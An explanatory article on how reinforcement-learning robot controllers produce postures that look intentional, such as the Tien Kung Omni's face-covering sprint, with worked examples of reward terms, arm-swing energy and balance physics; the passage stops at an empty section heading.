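# Learned robot movements that look intentional: how they arise, why people misread them, and how to explain them

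## A robot that seemed to hide its face, and how such controllers are trained

On 23 August 2026 a humanoid robot named Tien Kung Omni won the 400-metre small-group final at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, finishing in 45.66 seconds. It ran leaning well forward, with its hands up near its face and its hips twisting from side to side. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that viewers likened the gait to "a shy person hiding behind their hands". The developer, the Beijing research centre X-Humanoid, replied that nobody had designed the posture and that it had resulted from training.

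Many walking and running robots now learn to move through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. Engineers decide what earns reward but leave much of the movement open, so a robot can end up with a posture that no one asked for. Some of these postures resemble human gestures with an obvious meaning, such as hiding, flinching, guarding or striking. One can learn little about the robot from the resemblance without knowing how the movement came about, and for Omni that is only partly documented in public.

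### What viewers saw

Omni is 1.35 metres tall and weighs 39 kilograms, according to 华, 孙 and 孙 (2026), in *“捂脸跑”天工Omni机器人夺冠！娇羞跑姿背后暗藏硬核科技算法*, a report for the state-run Science and Technology Daily. It averaged nearly 8.8 metres a second. The runner-up finished in 48.47 seconds, according to 世界新聞網's *「嬌羞捂臉」中國小型款機器人跑姿萌翻全網*. X-Humanoid's larger robot, Tien Kung Ultra, won the large-group final the same day in 38.15 seconds, but Omni got the attention. A hashtag about the bashful winner reached the trending list, and *害羞但夺冠！机器人：姿势不重要，向前最重要* (2026), a digest from the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), repeated one viewer's joke that the robot had run so fast it was embarrassed. In Hong Kong, am730's *機械人神還原《功夫》紅底環羞澀跑姿爆紅* compared the gait to the walk of the tailor in the film *Kung Fu Hustle*.

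"Covering its face" is a loose description. Global Times described arms that were high and near the face but still swinging widely as the hips rotated, so the hands repeatedly passed in front of the head without settling there. A reporter in the arena for the news agency AFP saw something similar. In AFP's *Humanoids break records at Beijing Robot Games* (2026), an unnamed white-shelled robot, which may or may not have been Omni, "thrashed its arms side to side" in one 400-metre heat. Fans wondered aloud whether it would fall, and nobody in that passage interpreted the movement as shyness.

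### What the developer said, and where the reports disagree

Nearly every explanation of the gait traces back to Han Gang, the motion-control expert who led the Omni 400-metre team. "We initially designed Tien Kung Omni's gait around a human-style arm swing," he told Global Times. His team trained the robot in simulation with continuous rewards, and over many rounds the gait moved away from that design. Han explained that fast arm swinging puts a heavy load on the shoulder joints, which heat up and draw more energy, and said the robot could not have kept that up for 400 metres. With the hands near the face, he said, the arms carry little load while the legs keep their power. He added that the weak point changes with the distance, and that in a half-marathon his team has to watch the heat in the hip joints.

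Han also said that the robot found this way of running more comfortable. In *天工团队回应机器人捂脸跑夺冠* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he qualified this with "perhaps" and denied that the team had found a young girl for the robot to imitate. Global Times quoted him without the "perhaps". *Shy Robot* (2026), a Hindi report from Amar Ujala, described the gait as a well-thought-out strategy for staying ahead. The closest technical equivalent of "comfortable" is that this way of running earned a higher score in training than the alternatives tried.

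The reports conflict on how much the engineers specified. *ロボットの「恥ずかしそうに走る様子」が話題に！ そのわけは？* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版), cites an interview Han gave to China National Radio and says the engineers set only the goals and prescribed no movement. That is hard to reconcile with a planned arm swing. A Vietnamese account, Zing News' *Robot Trung Quốc vô địch nhờ kiểu chạy không giống ai*, suggests how both could be true. It says the team set speed and heat control as the main goals and supplied a human running posture as the initial standard. Training would then have begun near a human sprint, with too little in the reward to keep the robot's movement close to it.

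The reports also differ on what the reward contained. 世界新聞網, relaying an interview with Red Star News, lists speed and body heat among the goals. The DoNews trade column *“娇羞式”跑姿爆火背后，机器人进化出了最优解* (2026) describes a score after every run, with points for speed and deductions for overheated joints. am730 mentions a reward for speed and a deduction for falling, but no heat term. If the reward had a heat term, training directly discouraged working the shoulders hard, and Han's explanation restates part of what his team asked for. If it had none, the engineers worked out the heat explanation afterwards, and it needs more support.

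The reports also differ on balance. Global Times, the South Korean agency 뉴시스 (whose article retells the Global Times one) and the Japanese account all give shoulder load, heat and energy as the reasons, without mentioning balance. Two Chinese-language reports include it. 紫牛新闻's *“娇羞跑姿”机器人再夺金！拿下400米障碍赛冠军* (2026) adds that the posture significantly improves stability at high speed, but it is unclear whether that sentence, which follows Han's remarks about the shoulders, is attributed to him. am730 likewise describes the gait as less effortful and more stable. The claim is plausible because moving arms affect how a running body turns (discussed in "How energy use and balance shape the arms"), but it is a second explanation, and neither report quotes Han directly for it. Outside experts raised balance when Reuters asked them about the larger Tien Kung Ultra, but in the version on Bulgarian television,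 БНТ Новини's *Рекордният спринт на китайския робот показва предимствата и ограниченията на хуманоидите*, they were discussing that robot's short, quick steps, not its arms.

Hua and colleagues also report that the posture made the robot faster, but they don't compare its speed with and without the posture. According to DoNews, Omni's top speed was only six or seven metres a second a month before the race, and the team received new hardware two weeks before the start. Stronger joints could account for much of the improvement, regardless of what the arms were doing.

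All of this is the developer's own account, which reached the public mostly through Chinese state media and outlets that repeated their reports. None of the reports gives reward weights, training curves or shoulder temperatures. None cites an ablation either, which would mean retraining the robot without one part of the training setup, such as the heat term, to see whether the arms still rise. The closest published material is code for a different robot, the full-size Walker TienKung. UBTECH's *RL-based Gait Training and Deployment Guide* documents that training system. It shows how engineers can train a robot of this kind, but not how X-Humanoid trained Omni. Han's explanation is reasonable engineering and may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check it yet ("How to test whether a posture serves a purpose" explains what a check would involve).

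### How training produces a running controller

A controller is any system that commands a robot's joints. In the older approach, which Han contrasted with his own in the Zing News account, engineers write equations for the body's states and plan each movement. Reinforcement learning replaces most of that work with a policy, a learned function that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. The policy is usually a neural network.

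The policy takes observations as input and outputs actions. For a running humanoid, the observations typically include the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt and rotation of the torso, the target running speed and direction, and the policy's own previous output. The actions are most often one target angle per joint. The network's weights, which may number in the hundreds of thousands or more, determine how it computes actions from observations. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them.

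What the adjustment aims at is the reward function, a weighted sum of terms that the engineers choose. A simple one for a sprinter could look like this:

reward = w₁ × speed − w₂ × effort + w₃ × balance + w₄ × likeness to a human sprint

The simulator computes this sum at every time step. The goal of training is to maximise the total over a whole run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. An action that earns no reward now can therefore still raise the total if it prevents a stumble half a second later.

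The search runs thousands of simulated copies of the robot at once, each with small random variations in its actions. An algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had predicted, then adjusts the weights to make the better-than-expected actions more likely. At first the simulated robots fall over almost immediately, but after many millions of simulation steps they can run.

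An example with invented numbers shows how a gait can drift away from the one its designers planned. Suppose two ways of running are equally fast and equally steady, and the engineers have included a small reward for looking like a human sprinter:

| Term | Human-style arm swing | Hands near the face |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Effort | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Likeness to a human sprint | +0.10 | +0.02 |
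| Total | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The second gait has the higher total, although it scores worse on likeness, the only term that concerns appearance. No term in the table refers to a face. If the engineers doubled the weight on likeness, the ordinary arm swing would score 0.85 and the second gait 0.84. A posture that looks like a strong preference can therefore depend on a small difference in weights, which is one reason the missing weights for Omni matter.

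Training takes place in simulation because training on a real robot would be slow and would break it. But a simulator gets friction, motor strength and timing slightly wrong, and a policy that fits those errors closely may fail on the real machine. The usual remedy is to give each simulated run its own floor friction, body mass, motor strength and sensor delay, often with a few random shoves, and to require the policy to do well in all these conditions. This also affects how the robot moves, since a gait that works in every condition may be more cautious or more peculiar than the best gait for any single one.

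Engineers then transfer the policy from the simulated body to the real one. They often test it in a second simulator first, because a gait that depends on a quirk of one physics program tends to fail in another. UBTECH's guide describes this step for Walker TienKung, whose policy is trained in a system built on the simulator software IsaacLab and then checked in MuJoCo, a separate simulator. The policy then runs on the hardware, normally with its weights frozen. According to Han, Omni learned its gait in simulation, so it would have been repeating that gait on the track.

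### One control step

None of the reports gives Omni's control rate, but 50 policy steps a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, is common for legged robots. At that rate and its average speed, Omni would travel about 17 centimetres per policy step and go through about 2,300 policy steps between the start and the finish.

At the start of each step, encoders in the joints measure angles and speeds, and a motion sensor in the torso measures tilt and rotation. Software puts these numbers in a list and adds the commanded speed and direction. In a race, the robot needs a source for that direction. DoNews describes using radar to locate the robot on a prebuilt three-dimensional map, and says a human operator could give the start command but could not touch the remote control after that. 华 and colleagues also mention "compass data" as an input to training but don't explain it. It may be the robot's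 heading.

The network then multiplies and adds its way from this list to one number per joint. Take a shoulder joint with a default angle of 0.60 radians, and suppose the network's output, after scaling, is +0.10. The target angle becomes 0.70. The policy's part in the step ends there, and a simpler, faster loop takes over, often running several hundred times a second. It computes the turning force, or torque, for the motor:

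torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

Kp sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target, and Kd damps the motion. If the shoulder is at 0.50 radians, 0.20 radians short of its target, and moving towards it at 2 radians a second, with Kp at 80 and Kd at 2, the torque is 80 × 0.20 − 2 × 2, or 12 newton-metres. The motor electronics turn this into an electric current, and the arm accelerates upwards. Twenty milliseconds later, the sensors measure a slightly different body state and the policy produces a new target, quite possibly before the shoulder has reached the old one.

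The robot raises its arm over many such steps. A typical list of observations includes nothing about an audience or a face that the hands might cover. The policy in this arrangement maps the current readings to the current targets without planning ahead. Any appearance of foresight comes from training, which kept the weights whose outputs led to good results later in the run.

### Five sources of a purposeful-looking movement

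Some humanoids learn their movements differently from the way Han described. *Behavior Foundations for Quadruped Robots* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links recent progress in humanoid control to large collections of human motion-capture data and to motion tracking, where a policy learns to follow a recorded movement. *OMG* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing humanoid controllers into motion trackers and policies with few skills and heavily engineered rewards. A robot controlled by a motion tracker may lift its hands to its face because a person did so while being recorded, and on video this can look identical to a movement learned the way Han described.

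A purposeful-looking movement can come from any of five sources, and one robot may combine several. The sources differ in what they imply about intent. In the strict sense, intent means choosing a movement because the system represents an outcome and aims at it.

- A by-product of training is a posture that no one specified and that training kept because it came along with something the reward did score. Omni's raised hands belong in this group on Han's account, even if shoulder heat had its own penalty, because no reported term asked for hands near the face.

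- A directly rewarded movement has its own term in the reward function, either for the posture itself or for the protection it gives. The Walker TienKung code rewards a periodic gait, for example, so a regular stepping rhythm in that robot is something its engineers asked for.

- A scripted, copied or remotely operated movement comes from a person, who wrote it out in advance, performed it for a recording or steered the robot live. The learned part may be only the skill of following, as in the motion trackers that Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *OmniXtreme*, set out to improve, and any meaning in the gesture belongs to the person who supplied it.

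- Output outside the training conditions appears when the robot meets a situation unlike those in training, where nothing has shaped the policy's commands to make sense. Wright (2026), in *AI in Robotics*, describes a mild case, a Unitree G1 humanoid whose default policy could not walk stably with added hands and raised arms until his team trained a new one with varied arm poses.

- A movement chosen by a planning system starts above the policy, in software that compares possible outcomes, picks one and passes a command down to the controller. DoNews describes such a division in a tennis-playing robot from the Chinese company Galbot, where a "brain" predicts the ball's path and selects a shot and a "cerebellum" turns the choice into leg, trunk and arm movements.

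## How energy use and balance shape the arms

Training can produce a posture that nobody asked for because the posture raises the score on reward terms written for other purposes. For a running robot's arms, the terms most likely to matter are those affected by energy use and balance. Moving an arm takes torque, which most reward functions penalise. It also changes how the rest of the body turns, which affects speed and the risk of falling. These effects can favour different postures, so the result depends on how heavily the engineers weight each one.

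### Which reward terms act on the arms

A working reward function usually has more terms than the four-part sprinter's reward above. A typical one for a running humanoid is:

reward = w₁ exp(−(v − u)²/σ) − w₂ Σ τ² − w₃ Σ (a − a′)² − w₄ Σ e − w₅ Σ |q − q₀|

The first term compares the actual speed v with the commanded speed u, and σ sets how quickly the score drops as the two diverge. The sums run over all joints, including the shoulders and elbows. For each joint, τ is the torque, a and a′ are the current and previous target angles, e is how far the joint is past its safe range, q is its angle, and q₀ is its angle in a default pose the engineers chose.

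| Term | Effect on the arms |
|---|---|
| Speed tracking | None directly, but a swing that makes the robot slip or stumble lowers the score |
| Torque squared | Penalises shoulder and elbow effort, with four times the penalty for twice the torque |
| Action smoothness | Favours arms that move gently or hardly at all |
| Joint limits | Matters only near the extremes, for instance in a tightly folded elbow |
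| Deviation from the default pose | Pulls the arms towards the default angles |

Only the last term depends on arm position, and engineers often give it a low weight for the arms. The *Parameter Tuning Guide* for the Unitree G1 humanoid lists a weight of −0.1 for arm joints that leave the default pose, against −1.0 for the waist and for the hip joints that turn the leg or move it sideways. The penalty for a radian of error at the shoulder is therefore a tenth of the penalty at those hip joints. IsaacLab's reward code for another Unitree humanoid, which Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces, gives arms and hips the same weight of −0.2. A comment in the code describes both groups as "not essential for locomotion".

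A low weight can still have a large effect. Suppose raising both hands to the face moves two shoulder joints and two elbow joints one radian each from their defaults. At the G1 weight, the penalty is 0.4 per step, which is large when the speed term peaks at around 1, as it often does. The hands would probably stay down under such a reward. A robot that ends up with raised hands is more likely to have had a smaller weight on this term, no such term, or a default pose with the arms already partly raised. It isn't clear from the published accounts which of these applies to Omni.

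TienKung-Lab, the published training code for Walker TienKung, adds a reward for resembling recorded human movement. To explain why, UBTECH describes a plain reward that gives +1 for not falling, +1 for a speed close to the target and +1 for low energy use. According to the guide, this usually produces a strange, shaky, stiff gait that is nevertheless "numerically perfectly valid".

### How much a folded arm saves

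Han attributed Omni's gait to the load and heat that fast arm swinging puts on the shoulders. A simplified arm with invented numbers shows how large that effect could be. The arm is modelled as a uniform 3 kg rod, 0.6 metres long when straight and 0.3 metres long when the forearm folds flat against the upper arm. It swings 0.5 radians each way, twice a second.

The rod's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to start or stop its rotation, is I = mL²/3. That gives 0.36 kg·m² for the straight arm and 0.09 for the folded one. A swing of amplitude A at angular frequency ω has a peak angular acceleration of Aω², so the peak torque is IAω². With A = 0.5 and ω = 2π × 2, or about 12.6 radians a second, the peak torque is about 28 newton-metres for the straight arm and 7 for the folded one. The current in an electric motor is roughly proportional to its torque, and the heat in its windings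 grows with the square of the current, so folding the arm cuts this heating by a factor of 16.

That comparison overstates the benefit of folding the arm, because human sprinters don't run with straight arms. With the elbow at a right angle, the same arm has a moment of inertia of about 0.225 kg·m² and needs about 18 newton-metres of torque. Compared with that position, folding the arm completely reduces the heating by a factor of about 6.

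Gravity changes the result again. It pulls a hanging arm back towards the bottom of its swing, which is where the motor would otherwise have to push it. But if the robot raises its upper arm to horizontal, the shoulder motor has to hold up the arm's weight. For the folded arm that takes about 4.4 newton-metres all the time, even when the arm is still. The motor does no mechanical work while it holds the arm, but it still draws current and warms up. The table gives the average squared torque over a full swing, which is proportional to the heating:

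| Arm position | Without gravity, (N·m)² | With gravity, (N·m)² |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, hanging | 404 | 291 |
| Elbow at a right angle, upper arm hanging | 158 | 110 |
| Fully folded, upper arm hanging | 25 | 12 |
| Fully folded, upper arm horizontal | 25 | 42 |

In this model, folding the elbow greatly reduces shoulder heating, but raising the upper arm reverses part of that reduction. Compared with a human-style swing with the elbow at a right angle, the folded arm heats the shoulder about nine times less if the upper arm hangs, but only 2.6 times less if the upper arm is horizontal. Even with the upper arm hanging, fully folding the elbow brings the hand up to about shoulder height, which may be close to the face on a small robot with a short neck. Han's explanation therefore works best if Omni's upper arms stayed fairly low. If they were high, shoulder heat alone explains the posture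 less well, because folding the elbows with the upper arms down would have produced less heat.

Faster swinging strengthens his case, since the inertial torque grows with the square of the frequency while the arm's weight stays the same. At three swings a second, even the folded arm with the upper arm horizontal produces just over a fifth of the heat of the human-style swing. The motor's spinning rotor weakens the case because, acting through the gears, it adds inertia that folding does not reduce. An extra 0.05 kg·m² of inertia would lower the gravity-free factor of 6 to about 4.

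Training responds to this saving only as far as the reward measures it. If the leg joints together contribute 15,000 to the sum of squared torques, folding both arms from a right angle while the upper arms hang would save about 200, or little more than 1 per cent. If the engineers instead divide each torque by the maximum its motor can sustain, a small shoulder motor counts for much more. A penalty on mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed, is zero when an arm is held still. The unanswered question about a heat term in Omni's reward therefore bears directly on Han's explanation.

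### Why swinging arms help balance

When a person or a humanoid runs, one leg swings forward while the other swings back. Because the legs are on opposite sides of the body, both movements turn the body in the same direction when seen from above. Angular momentum about the vertical axis measures this turning. For a limb moving forwards or backwards, it is roughly the limb's mass times its speed times its sideways distance from the body's midline.

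Suppose each leg acts like a 5 kg mass, 0.1 metres from the midline, moving at 4 metres a second relative to the body. The two legs together have an angular momentum of 4 kg·m²/s. If both feet are off the ground, the body's total angular momentum can't change, so the torso and arms have to turn the other way. A foot on the ground can supply a twisting force, but only as much as friction allows before it slips.

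Arms that swing in the opposite direction to the legs offset part of this rotation. If the two 3 kg arms from the earlier example are 0.2 metres from the midline, they contribute about 2.3 kg·m²/s when swinging straight and about 1.1 when fully folded, against the legs' 4. Folding cuts the inertial torque to a quarter but also halves the arms' contribution to balance. The robot then has to make up the difference another way, perhaps by twisting its torso or sweeping its arms from side to side. Omni's rotating hips and wide arm movements are consistent with this, although no published measurement shows that they served that purpose.

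Collins, Adamczyk and Kuo (2009), in *Dynamic arm swinging in human walking*, built a walking model with free-swinging arms and no motors driving its limbs. To test the role of arm swing in people, they then measured ten people walking with a normal swing, with their arms bound or held still, and with a reversed swing in which the right arm moved with the right leg. Walking with a normal swing used about 12 per cent less energy than walking with the arms immobile, according to Hopkin, in *Swinging Arms Save Energy*. Without arm swing, the twisting moment between foot and ground rose by 63 per cent.

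The reversed swing is the most useful comparison for Omni. It reduced the energy the shoulder muscles used, but Medical Xpress' *Out on a limb* (2009) reports that it raised the walkers' metabolic rate by a quarter. Because an arm movement can save energy at the shoulders while the body as a whole uses more, cooler shoulders in a robot do not show that its whole gait is more efficient.

However, in *Control and function of arm swing in human walking and running*, Pontzer, Holloway and colleagues (2009) found that restricting arm swing did not change how much energy people used to move. Their measurements supported a passive account in which motion from the legs and pelvis travels through the trunk and swings the arms, which damp the body's rotation. They also point out that even simple physical models develop a human-like arm swing when their legs move.

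de Graaf, Hubert and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of arm swing on cost of transport during walking*, had 12 people walk on a treadmill at 1.25 metres a second with seven kinds of arm swing, from reversed to greatly exaggerated. Vertical angular momentum and the twisting moment at the ground generally fell as the swing grew, except at the largest swing. The effect on balance is therefore better supported than the exact energy saving.

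Running may also differ from walking. *Control and function of arm swing in human walking and running* treats the swing as passive in both, but *Active Arm Swing During Running Improves Rotational Stability of the Upper Body* describes it as mostly active in running. The speed of the swing could help explain this difference. As a pendulum, the straight 0.6-metre arm would swing freely about 0.8 times a second. Walkers swing their arms at close to that rate, so gravity supplies much of the torque, but at two swings a second muscles or motors have to supply most of it. A robot arm whose geared shoulder motor keeps pulling it towards a target angle does not hang as loosely as a relaxed human arm, so a robot may have to use energy for a swing that takes a walking person almost none.

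### Gaits and arm swings that training found

Learned controllers have produced recognisable movements from general rewards for years. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained several simulated bodies on varied terrain with a simple reward for forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn as the obstacles required, without rewards for those movements. The researchers attributed this to the varied terrain and noted that locomotion is known to be sensitive to the choice of reward.

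Effort penalties can produce more specific patterns. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained four-legged robots to move while using as little mechanical energy as possible. The real robots adopted different gaits at different speeds, and on ideal terrain these looked like the gaits of horses and sheep. On rough ground the same method produced irregular stepping. The training used no animal recordings, so the resemblance came from the combination of legs, speed and energy use.

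A closer parallel to Omni is an arm swing that appeared in Digit, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall that weighs 45 kilograms. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) gave its policy no reference movement for the arms and no explicit constraint on arm swing. The trained robot still swung its right arm forward as it lifted its left leg, as people do. The reward penalised energy use, so the researchers suggested that the swing might save energy. This remains a hypothesis, because they report no energy figures for the tests they mention with the arms swinging normally, held to the body and swinging in reverse, and they describe no version trained without the energy terms. According to the developers, both Digit's ordinary-looking swing and Omni's odd-looking raised hands emerged without anyone specifying them.

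More recent work rewards the balancing effect directly. Lee, Jeon and Kim (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a 24.9 kg humanoid whose arms make up almost 23 per cent of its mass. They trained one policy for the legs and another for the arms. The leg policy earned reward for following the commanded speed and stepping rhythm. The arm policy earned it for keeping the whole body's angular momentum close to a target:

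arm reward = exp(−((k̂ − k)/(1 + |k̂|))²/σ)

Here k is the actual angular momentum about the vertical axis, and k̂ is the value the commanded movement would require. The reward is highest when the two match, and a second term rewards arm movements that reduce unwanted rotation about the horizontal axes. The robot learned to swing its arms opposite to its legs because this cancels the legs' rotation, even though no reward term describes an arm swing.

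Lee and her colleagues compared this policy in simulation with two others, one with fixed arms and one with arms that could move but had no momentum reward. Over ten walking steps, the policy with the momentum reward produced the lowest peak twisting moment at the ground. The policy with free arms but no momentum reward produced the highest, which shows that training can leave a robot with arm movements that make its balance worse. In a separate test with random disturbances to the torso, the policy with the momentum reward extended the range from which the robot recovered by about 23 per cent compared with fixed arms. The tests covered walking, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a sprint.

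Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, used a similar idea for a Unitree G1 that learned to stand, walk and run:

momentum reward = −L² − 0.4 (L_left − L_right)²

L is the whole body's angular momentum about the vertical axis, and L_left and L_right are the arms' contributions. The first part penalises any leftover rotation. The second is smallest when both arms turn the body equally in the same direction, which happens when one swings forward as the other swings back. It is also zero when both arms are still, so the incentive to swing comes from the first part. The reward also includes an arm-energy term, which discourages larger movements than necessary.

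In simulation, the robot's arms and legs had nearly equal and opposite angular momentum while it ran. On the real G1, Peng and colleagues showed only standing, walking and the change from walking to standing. They did not report a version trained without the momentum reward, so their results don't separate its effect from those of the other reward terms.

### Why loosely constrained joints can settle anywhere

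A running robot's legs have little freedom because a badly placed foot soon causes a fall, but its arms have much more. Many arm postures may give almost the same total reward, in which case training only weakly favors any one of them.

Suppose that a robot earns a reward of 0.818 per step with its hands at its waist and 0.820 with them at its chest, while random variation changes the measured reward by 0.01 from one batch of simulated runs to the next. The difference between the postures is real but much smaller than the noise. Which posture the robot learns may depend on the network's random starting weights, the default pose, or the movements the robot happened to try early on, so two training runs with the same reward could produce visibly different arm postures.

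The rest of the body then adapts to whichever posture came first. If the arms rise early in training, the legs and torso learn to balance with them raised. Lowering the arms later can make the robot less stable until the legs adjust, so small changes towards the better posture reduce the reward. Training can stay with the first solution, called a local optimum, even if another combination of arm and leg movements would score higher.

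Digit shows some of this arbitrariness. Radosavovic and colleagues reported that the motors on its two sides did not follow identical paths and that it moved sideways better to the left than to the right. They listed this as a limitation, and nothing they describe about the walking task favours the left. A viewer might take the difference for a habit or preference, but it could be an artefact of training.

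Adding more reward terms does not always solve the problem. Lee and her colleagues also trained a single whole-body policy on the sum of all the arm and leg rewards. After 400 training iterations, it followed the commanded speed less closely, on average over ten random starts, than the separate arm and leg policies did. The researchers attributed this to conflicts between the rewards, which made them hard to weight against each other. Raising the weight on arm posture may therefore make the arms neater but the running worse.

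### Pulling posture back towards the human norm

A more direct remedy is to reward resemblance to human movement. Figure, the American company that makes the Figure 02 humanoid, does this for walking. Its *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* explains that a policy trained by reinforcement learning may miss features of human walking, such as landing on the heel, pushing off with the toe and swinging the arms in time with the legs. The company therefore rewards its robot for mimicking reference trajectories of human walking. The reward also includes terms for speed, power consumption and robustness to pushes and uneven ground. The resulting arm swing is copied from reference movements and adapted to the robot through training, so its human appearance is deliberate. Figure does not report how much the mimicry slows the robot or increases its energy use.

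TienKung-Lab uses a looser method called adversarial motion priors, or AMP. Instead of requiring the robot to follow one recorded stride, it rewards movements that could have come from a collection of recordings. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell short pieces of recorded human movement from pieces of the robot's movement. In the standard version, engineers train it to output D = +1 for a recording and D = −1 for the robot, and the style reward is:

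style reward = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

The reward is 1 if the discriminator classifies the robot's movement as a recording (D = 1) and 0 if it classifies it as the robot's (D = −1). The training program adds this to the rewards for speed and other goals. As the robot improves, the discriminator learns to detect smaller differences, so the policy has to match the recordings more closely to keep getting the reward. Running with the hands near the face would score badly unless someone in the recordings had run that way. UBTECH says the default training takes 50,000 iterations, or about 18 hours on one high-end graphics card.

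Imitating human recordings has drawbacks that depend on the robot. The recorded person's limb lengths, joint limits and weight distribution differ from the robot's, and Peng and colleagues note that these mismatches can make imitation worse. They add that controllers trained on a limited set of recordings may fail when they meet new commands or disturbances. Lee's team objects that the person also has more movable joints than the robot, so a movement that suits the person may do nothing for the robot's balance or speed.

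In the arm example above, holding the elbow at a sprinter's right angle produced about nine times as much shoulder heat as folding the arm fully with the upper arm down. A strong style reward could have given Omni a more familiar gait, but if Han is right about the shoulders, it could also have made it harder for Omni to keep up its speed for 400 metres.

Some engineers limit style rewards to the movements that benefit from them. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning with Selective Adversarial Motion*, Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk, goose-step, run, climb stairs and jump. They found that stability and expressive, dynamic movement place conflicting demands on training, so they used the AMP style reward only for regular gaits where stability is critical, such as walking and goose-stepping.

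## Why a policy trained not to fall can look afraid

A robot looks frightened when it crouches, spreads its feet and flings out its arms after someone bumps it. Training can produce these movements because a fall usually reduces the reward far more than extra effort or an untidy posture does. In many training setups a fall also ends the episode, so the robot loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

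### What a fall costs

Ending a training episode when the robot falls is called early termination. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a system for training simulated characters, a character that falls gets zero reward for the remaining time. The rule also saves training time, because characters would otherwise spend most of their early attempts struggling on the ground.

Engineers define failure differently for different robots. *Robust and Versatile Bipedal Jumping Control through Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ends the episode when the pelvis drops below 0.55 metres, which limits how low the robot can crouch. *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also ends the episode if one leg hits another part of the body.

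Many reward functions add a survival bonus, a small reward for every step in which the robot has not fallen. Suppose the bonus is 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot that never falls earns:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

The same expression, 1/(1 − γ), gives the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. Here it is 100 steps, or 2 seconds at 50 steps a second. Rewards count for gradually less the further away they are. A reward 2 seconds away counts for 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, falling to 8 per cent at 5 seconds and less than 1 per cent at 10 seconds. These settings are realistic. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used both a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 policy steps a second.

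If the robot is going to fall in half a second, it will collect about 22 points and lose the other 78. Any movement that makes this fall one percentage point less likely is therefore worth about 0.78 points, nearly as much as the bonus for a whole step. Such a movement can raise the policy's expected score even if it takes a lot of effort and an odd posture.

This result doesn't require the survival bonus. Without it, if running at the target speed earns 1 point per step, an immediate fall still loses the policy about 100 points.

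### How the score produces crouching, wide stances and flailing arms

The mechanics of balance determine which movements prevent falls. Yang, Komura and Li (2018), in *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula for the capture point, the point on the ground where a robot can step to bring itself to a stop:

capture point = x + v√(z/g)

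Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, v is its speed, z is its height and g is gravitational acceleration. Suppose a shove sends the centre of mass forward at 0.5 metres a second, and the toes reach 0.12 metres ahead of it. If the centre of mass is 0.7 metres high, the capture point is 0.134 metres ahead, just beyond the toes, so the ankles alone can't stop the fall. If the robot crouches until its centre of mass is 0.5 metres high, the capture point is only 0.113 metres ahead and the robot can stay where it is.

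A wide stance does the same for sideways shoves. At a sideways speed of 0.5 metres a second, the capture point is outside the feet if they are 0.1 metres either side of the midline, but stays between them if they are 0.2 metres either side.

If the capture point is already beyond the foot, the robot has to step soon. In this model, with the centre of mass 0.7 metres high, the distance between the toes and the capture point doubles about every 0.19 seconds. By stepping early, the robot can take a short step instead of a long one, so training favours the quick, stuttering steps that a viewer may take for panic.

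Windmilling the arms can briefly slow a fall. The straight arm from the earlier example has a moment of inertia of 0.36 kg·m². Two of them turning forwards at 10 radians a second carry about 7.2 kg·m²/s of angular momentum. In a 35 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres, this could slow a forward fall by roughly 0.3 metres a second. The effect lasts only while the arms keep turning, which is why they go round in circles, but it may last long enough for a foot to land.

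The movement also incurs only a small penalty. Bringing both arms up to speed in a fifth of a second takes about 18 newton-metres at each shoulder. If the torque penalty is 0.0001 times squared torque, the whole movement loses about 0.65 points of reward. The policy more than recovers that loss if the movement makes a fall even one percentage point less likely. Whether a particular policy learns to do it depends on its torque penalty, its shoulder limits and how often the robot is shoved during training.

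Simulated robots whose knees happen to be bent when a shove arrives fall less often, so training makes bent knees more likely without the policy calculating the mechanics. If the shoves come without warning, the policy does better by keeping the robot slightly crouched all the time, so the trained robot may look wary even in an empty room.

Contact penalties encourage a robot to keep its feet apart, so that its legs don't collide, and its elbows out, so that its arms don't hit its body. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) resets the episode at any torso contact above 1 newton (about the weight of 100 grams), which strongly encourages the policy to keep its torso well away from obstacles.

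Randomising friction, mass and motor strength during training adds to this caution. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* that this happens because the policy cannot tell which conditions it is in. If the floor might be slippery, the policy has to move as though it is.

### Robots that hesitate

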